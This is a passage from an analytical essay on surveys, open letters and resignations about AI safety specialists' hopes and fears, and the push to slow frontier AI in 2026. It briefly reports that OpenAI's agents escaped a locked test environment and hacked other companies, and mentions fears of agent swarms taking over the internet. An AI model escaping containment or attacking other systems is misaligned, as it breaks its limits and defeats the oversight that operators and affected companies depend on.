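When asked where the field should direct more resources, 43 of the 59 attendees surveyed chose the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example to establish a permanent dictatorship. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), this danger averaged +0.78, while takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. These ratings measure what attendees thought the field neglected, so an attendee could regard misaligned AI as the greatest danger and still think that enough people were working on it. When choosing up to three kinds of work to expand, attendees most often picked advocacy, policy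 and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 per cent picked technical safety research.

On average, these leaders wanted more resources (+0.51) for "better futures" work, which aims to make the long-run future as good as possible, not just to avoid extinction. Two respondents described futures they did not count as disempowerment. One was a future shaped by considered human preferences, even if people as they exist today were no longer around. The other was a deliberate handover to a successor species, possibly AI, that kept many human values.

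Those two remarks are close to transhumanism and the milder forms of successionism, and they come from people who work on existential risk. Two comments are too few to show how common such hopes were among the 59, but they show that people can give the same probability of "disempowerment" while disagreeing about whether it would be a disaster for AI to replace humanity.

The survey drew immediate criticism on publication. One attendee of such events estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He complained that the organisers had selected people partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, sent them essays promoting those ideas, and then polled them. The organisers accepted that the group was selective but thought that many attendees had replied before reading the essays. Other readers asked whether the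 organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus, including campaigners for a pause and academics in machine learning.

The survey also had no separate option for slowing AI development, so although it measured perceived risk well, it gave little information about willingness to slow down. One respondent wanted to add that option and rate it "much more".

### Alignment researchers and effective altruists

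AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, did ask about slowing down AI development. In 2024 it surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers the researchers, and a longer post, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, compares the two groups. AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so researchers who don't read those websites had little chance of taking part. It offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response.

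More than 60 per cent of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. In the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 70 per cent of respondents opposed a pause lasting until safety mechanisms were in place. The questions were worded differently, but alignment researchers seem much more willing to slow down than the wider field.

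They did not think this required them to avoid all research that might make AI more capable. Most rejected the idea that advancing AI and aligning it are mutually exclusive goals, although they expected their colleagues to accept it. AE Studio suggests they thought the rest of the industry was moving so fast that their own work could hardly speed it up. Someone can also want the whole field to slow down without believing that one person's restraint would achieve this.

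Both groups leaned left, though alignment researchers did so less strongly:

| Characteristic | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Politically progressive to some extent | About 55% | About 80% |
| Conservative | 4 people | 2 people |
| Respect for tradition and authority | Low | Low |
| Compassion | High | Higher |
| Liberty | Leaned slightly towards | Leaned slightly away |

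The last three rows come from a standard questionnaire about moral values. "Liberty" here means highly valuing personal freedom and private wealth, and resisting government control.

AE Studio also tested whether personality and moral values could predict a researcher's opinions, using a random forest, a statistical method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The predictions were better than chance, and the liberty score was the most useful single item for predicting support for a pause. AE Studio finds this sensible, presumably because a government would have to enforce a pause. But the ranking does not show whether researchers with higher liberty scores were more or less likely to support a pause, or by how much, and even the most useful predictor may be weak. The result fits Bao's finding that scientists' values somewhat predict their views of AI, and it suggests that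 future surveys should ask about distrust of government, especially if they ask about bans.

The alignment researchers surveyed did not think that current work was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, but they were more hopeful about making significant progress by then than they expected one another to be. Respondents who led alignment organisations were also more optimistic by temperament than the others. They agreed more, for example, that they see the glass as half full. However, only about 22 respondents led or helped to lead such an organisation, and an optimistic temperament is different from techno-optimism, since a cheerful person may have no particular faith in technology.

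The effective altruists' answers bear on the TESCREAL thesis, which treats effective altruism and longtermism as parts of one bundle. Only about a quarter agreed that the movement should focus mainly on causes concerned with the long-run future. Respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than work on AI risk, but wrongly predicted that other members would put AI risk first. A comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* disputes how far this result applies to the whole movement, citing larger surveys in which global poverty was only marginally ahead of AI risk, animal welfare was well behind both, and the most engaged members favoured longtermist causes. On either account, many effective altruists are not primarily longtermists, though the most influential members may be.

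### How selection can join hope to fear

The two surveys give much better evidence of safety specialists' fears than of their hopes for technology. Neither the summit's question about extinction nor AE Studio's about temperament shows whether a specialist wants longer lives, greater intelligence or the settlement of space. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom clearly combine such hopes with a fear of AI, and the remarks about successor species suggest that some less famous specialists do too, but these answers are not enough to estimate how many.

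Even if it turned out to be very common for specialists to have both high hopes for technology and a fear of AI, that would not show that hope makes people afraid. Suppose that among 1,000 young researchers, half have high hopes for technology, half fear AI, and the two attitudes are unrelated. Then 250 people would have both attitudes, 250 only the hope, 250 only the fear, and 250 neither.

People who are both hopeful and afraid have the most reason to work on AI safety, because they think a wonderful future is in danger. Suppose that 20 per cent of them enter the field, along with 4 per cent of those who are only afraid, 2 per cent of those who are only hopeful, and none of the rest. The field would gain 50 + 10 + 5 = 65 people, of whom 77 per cent would be both hopeful and afraid, compared with 25 per cent of the original 1,000.

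Selection also affects forecasts, since few people who think AGI is far off become safety specialists. Researchers who worry about the harm AI does today are more likely to work in "AI ethics" and attend different conferences. The summit's early AGI forecasts therefore partly reflect who becomes a safety specialist. The optimism of alignment organisations' leaders partly reflects selection too, since people who think a problem is hopeless rarely found an organisation to solve it.

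Anthropic's recruitment may work in a similar way. One summit attendee said that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the leading companies. If so, some people pass through both kinds of selection, and employees may have been concerned about safety before they were hired.

### Strong AI in China

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey in China that asked directly whether people should develop strong AI, defined as AI that matches people in every aspect of intelligence or surpasses them. The survey received 1,032 valid responses from May to July 2021. About 14 per cent of respondents were AI scholars and 15 per cent developed AI technology, so roughly 300 worked in the field. The others were natural scientists, scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and people in other occupations.

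Zeng and Sun published the questionnaire online and spread it through the messaging service WeChat, so the respondents are not a random sample of anyone. They also invited a group of experts through four Chinese scientific organisations, and 63 respondents held honours from these bodies. The honoured experts' answers were close to everyone else's:

| Opinion | All respondents | Honoured experts |
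|---|---|---|
| Strong AI should be developed | 77% | 79% |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans | 68% | 72% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | 69% | 69% |
| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with strong AI | 69% | 76% |

If the same people answered both questions, at least 45 per cent of all respondents and about half of the honoured experts thought both that strong AI endangers humanity and that people should build it anyway. The Asian-educated researchers in Grace's 2023 survey were likewise both more hopeful and more fearful than their colleagues.

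Respondents could answer yes whether they saw an even chance of extinction or one chance in a thousand, so the 68 per cent does not measure how large they thought the risk was. Someone who saw one chance in a thousand could easily consider the benefits worth it. The question about development included no dates or conditions, so a respondent could answer yes and still want to wait for decades.

Respondents who worked in AI were more optimistic than the rest. More than 76 per cent of them thought that strong AI was achievable, and they were less likely than people in other fields to see an existential risk. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences, a group of only about 55, were the least keen on development, although 64 per cent of them still supported it. The honoured experts were slightly more likely than the average respondent to see an existential risk, but a difference of four percentage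 points in a group of about 60 could easily be due to chance.

Most of the reasons respondents gave for building strong AI were practical. They most often mentioned replacing or enhancing human abilities to raise productivity, and many wrote about more convenient lives or machines that could do dangerous work. Some of the honoured experts gave more ambitious reasons, including expanding human intelligence, enabling people to understand and transcend themselves, and exploring the universe. These are transhumanist aims, though not labelled as such, and Zeng and Sun do not say how many people mentioned them. The most common worry about risks was that people would be unable to control strong AI. Unemployment and inequality were also common concerns.

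Zeng and Sun conclude that Chinese researchers expect strong AI somewhat later than researchers elsewhere, but their comparison is doubtful. They report that 88 per cent of respondents in AI chose a date up to and including "after 2120", and compare this with an earlier survey in which AI experts gave 2109 as the year with a 90 per cent chance of human-level machines. "After 2120" has no upper limit, so the 88 per cent includes everyone who expected strong AI to arrive eventually. The remaining 12 per cent presumably thought it never would. Among the honoured experts, only three expected AI to reach a human level of autonomy by 2030, while about a fifth thought it would get no further than a fruit fly's level.

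These answers are more than five years old, and Zeng and Sun note that few people in China were discussing AGI at the time. Later public statements give some idea of what senior scientists think now. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses such statements to show that China is pursuing several routes to general AI besides language models. It adds that the government sponsors research on instilling values in AI, partly for safety. Scientists who depend on government funding may be careful about what they say in public, whereas Zeng and Sun's respondents were anonymous.

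Yi Zeng himself has come to advocate caution. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a February interview headlined "Better slow than sorry", he discussed a call for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence and argued that safety should come first. The interview's publication in a state newspaper suggests that Chinese researchers can argue publicly for going slowly. A new survey would be needed to find out how many of those who wanted strong AI in 2021 would now agree with him.

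## Letters, resignations and other action on slowing AI

Public letters and resignations are often harder to interpret than survey answers, because people sign letters they only half agree with and leave jobs for several reasons at once. One would still expect them to reflect stronger convictions, since signing a letter can annoy an employer and resigning means losing a salary, while most surveys are anonymous and take a few minutes.

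### Four public requests

Since 2023, AI researchers have signed four widely reported statements about AI's risks or its speed, which differ greatly in what they would require:

| Date | What the signatories asked for | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Laboratories should stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak |
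| May 2023 | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio |
| October 2025 | "A prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon |
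| July 2026 | The US government should back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development" | Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI |

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was the only one with a deadline. Its signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. But they also looked forward to "a flourishing future with AI" and wrote that they did not want to pause AI development in general.

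Altman criticised that letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", Fortune (2023) reported. Two months later he signed the statement on extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Hassabis and Amodei as signatories, so the heads of three leading companies agreed that their products might contribute to human extinction. But the statement did not commit them to any specific action, and all three went on training more powerful models. Meta's leaders did not sign. Neither did Yann LeCun, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

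The October 2025 statement attracted a much more varied group, including evangelical leaders, actors and a retired US admiral as well as AI researchers (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). People with such different views of human nature and technology can hardly share one ideology, yet they all supported a conditional ban.

### Why experts signed the pause letter

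Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the March 2023 letter why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed 143 people, including the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signatory linked to MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", but welcomed a public statement by technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that the letter could affect the public. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

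Some signatories hoped to give companies an excuse to be careful, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. A large majority did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter describe, and worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. One exception was the software researcher James Koppel, who argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity.

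All the respondents were also excited about some part of the field. The philosopher Steve Petersen imagined AI leading to fusion energy and cures for cancer, and Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT, was enthusiastic about drug discovery. Their techno-optimism, in the everyday sense, therefore did not stop them from signing.

Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed took part, and the questionnaire did not cover life extension or other kinds of human enhancement. The study therefore can't show how many signatories were transhumanists. But it does show that people can sign a letter from an institute concerned with existential risk without sharing its outlook.

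Andrew Barto, one of the interviewees, shared the 2024 Turing Award with Richard Sutton for their work on reinforcement learning. Barto told Struckman and Kupiec that industry needed strong regulation that did not inhibit research, and he later also signed the statement on extinction. Sutton expects AI to succeed humanity and opposes calls for a pause. They developed the same methods and wrote the standard textbook on them together, so their disagreement does not come from different technical training.

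People can also oppose a pause for reasons unrelated to transhumanism. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan opposed the one proposed in the March 2023 letter because they thought AI was less powerful than the pause's supporters believed. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they agreed that misinformation, effects on work and safety were serious problems, but argued that the letter focused on speculative versions of them and distracted people from harm that AI was already doing. They also feared that exaggerating AI's powers would encourage companies to lock down their models, which would make the real risks harder to study.

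### From 15 employees to more than 1,000

Very few people at the leading companies publicly supported the October 2025 statement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories, none of them in leadership. Nine months later, more than 1,000 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

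The July 2026 request was much milder. The signatories wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown and did not yet ask anyone to change the pace of development, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He thinks the wording was deliberately vague about the risks so that people who disagreed about them could all sign. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so many employees could sign it without defying their employer. The 15 employees who signed the 2025 call for a prohibition had no such endorsement, which makes their signatures stronger evidence of personal conviction.

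Circumstances had also changed between the two statements. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 21 July, a week before the letter appeared, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Some employees may have become more worried, while others may have held the same opinion for years and finally found a letter they could accept. It is impossible to tell from the number of signatures how common each reason was.

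The milder request also fits what experts have said in surveys. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. But most respondents to the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence rejected an open-ended pause. The samples differed, but many experts seem willing to pause if there is evidence of a specific danger, but not to begin an open-ended pause immediately.

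By early August the letter had 1,324 signatories, according to the software developer Willison (2026). An earlier copy of the list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names and 70 comments. The comments show how many opinions fit under one request:

- Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought that people might soon urgently want an international slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development.
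- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option of slowing down.
- Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.
- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advanced.
- Nate Kratzer of Meta thought that good outcomes were the most likely, but that the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously.

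Vie McCoy of OpenAI came closest to explicit transhumanism. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, McCoy looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures" shared with many artificial superintelligences, and told accelerationist followers that they had a common commitment to "eliminating death and disease". McCoy opposed stopping AI development and promised to fight a permanent pause, but thought that coordination now could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. McCoy's signature is consistent with these hopes if a slowdown makes the future McCoy wants more likely to arrive safely.

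The letter's success is weak evidence about the views of employees who did not sign. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, compared the number of signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The staff counts include people in sales and other jobs far from research, some of whom may never have seen the letter. Others may have supported its aims but distrusted governments, or thought the request too weak. It would be a mistake to assume that everyone who signed opposes rapid progress or that everyone else is an accelerationist.

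### An optimist who came to favour slowing down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) began with the same hopes for medicine as *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei described these hopes as personal, because his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later and he himself had survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable 50 years earlier. He nevertheless concluded that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable.

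Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet. As with Yudkowsky's earlier reversal, his hopes had not changed.

He also thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful agents. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the danger. Nick Bostrom similarly advises saving most of the waiting for the stage when researchers can study the real system. This reasoning shows that people could oppose the 2023 letter because of its timing.

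Under his September plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like that of employees. With government help, companies in democratic countries would coordinate their pace, and those countries would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI could improve itself, and measures to pace the most advanced work. He suggested, for example, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

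Amodei still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it would withhold great benefits, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes people can build powerful AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His support for slowing down therefore depends on factual beliefs about China, his own company and the prospects for alignment research. Someone who shared his values but disagreed with any of these beliefs could reach a different conclusion.

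### Self-interest and "regulatory capture"

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the critic David Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but he does not want the industry to police itself. If everyone slowed down equally, the leading company would keep its lead, so its head has an interest in how regulators set the pace even if his concern is sincere.

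David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, was harsher. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that he called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for example by supporting rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that a safety threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations would burden smaller developers, since leading models use about 100 times as much computing power. That is a good reason to examine the threshold, and regulators could address it by setting a higher one.

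Amodei can cite steps that apply only to Anthropic. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new leading model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

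A delay that costs the company money is better evidence of concern than an essay, and it puts no burden on competitors. But the delay could also help Anthropic's business. A stolen model would hurt the company commercially, and Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when a reputation for care could reassure investors. A long, expensive delay that the company did not announce would be stronger evidence, but outsiders would seldom hear of it.

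### Fear of rivals

According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks also asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. A common answer is that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both prefer a slow, safe race to a fast, dangerous one, but each gains an advantage by going fast whatever the other does. Both will then go fast, and only a rule that binds them both can prevent it. An observer might conclude that accelerationists ran both companies, even though neither company wanted this outcome.

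Some signatories of the July letter seem to have had an easier problem in mind, in which each company would gladly slow down if it were sure the others would. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. If companies are that willing, trust and a reliable way to check compliance could be enough, without heavy penalties. Competition law may still hinder coordination, and Amodei thinks some forms of it would require government support.

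People who want to build AI quickly for ideological reasons can also blame the competition. As long as the race continues, it is difficult to tell this motive from fear of rivals. A more revealing test would be whether companies joined a binding, verifiable agreement that their main competitors had already accepted.

### Money, careers and political donations

Shares give employees of AI companies a reason to oppose a slowdown and to believe that their products are safe. They can also be a reason to support caution, because a serious accident could lead to public anger and severe laws. An employee's policy preference therefore cannot be predicted from their financial interest alone. University researchers may have other interests, such as grants or access to a company's models.

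Career risk probably keeps some people quiet. Of the 1,134 signatories on the July list, 267 (nearly a quarter) were anonymous. Some may have feared trouble at work because their companies had not endorsed the letter, and others may have disliked publicity. People who support a slowdown but fear the consequences of signing anything, even anonymously, appear only in surveys.

Political donations are another possible source of evidence. In the United States, campaigns must report the name, occupation and employer of people who give them more than $200, so anyone can look up donations by employees of particular companies. These records would miss small donors and the many AI researchers who cannot legally donate because they are neither citizens nor permanent residents. A donation may also have more to do with taxes or abortion than with AI.

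In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Marc Andreessen's investment firm were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Each donation matched its donor's public position on regulation, which is also a business position. The donations came from an executive, an investment firm and a company, so they are not evidence of what ordinary employees think.

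### Leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon of Anthropic signed the July letter and resigned in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The resignation drew a lot of public attention to AI risk. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested it was "orchestrated". Even if Coxon coordinated the announcement with other people, that would not show that the warning was insincere.

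On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Amodei, by contrast, writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to mention those practices to the companies they turned down. He has found that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Both men take the danger seriously enough to have signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but they disagree about whether a worried researcher does more good inside a leading company or outside it.

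When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take such shares away. His refusal is strong evidence that he sincerely valued the freedom to warn people, but it does not show what future he hoped for.

Kokotajlo and five co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, have since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, a far longer delay than Amodei has proposed. According to Axios' *First look*, they want the United States and China to agree to a slowdown that each can verify, with several companies in several countries advancing gradually. Companies would be open about everything except the numbers that make up their trained models, so that outsiders could check their work. The group does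 not think that people can prevent superintelligence for ever, but it wants society to have more time to prepare.

Decisions to leave or stay can also change survey results. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 300 of whom are very worried about AI. Each year 20 per cent of the worried employees leave, compared with 5 per cent of the others, and the company hires nobody. After three years about 154 worried employees and 600 others remain, so the worried share has fallen from 30 to about 20 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. If many employees follow Bengio's advice, later polls of company staff could look more optimistic for this reason alone.
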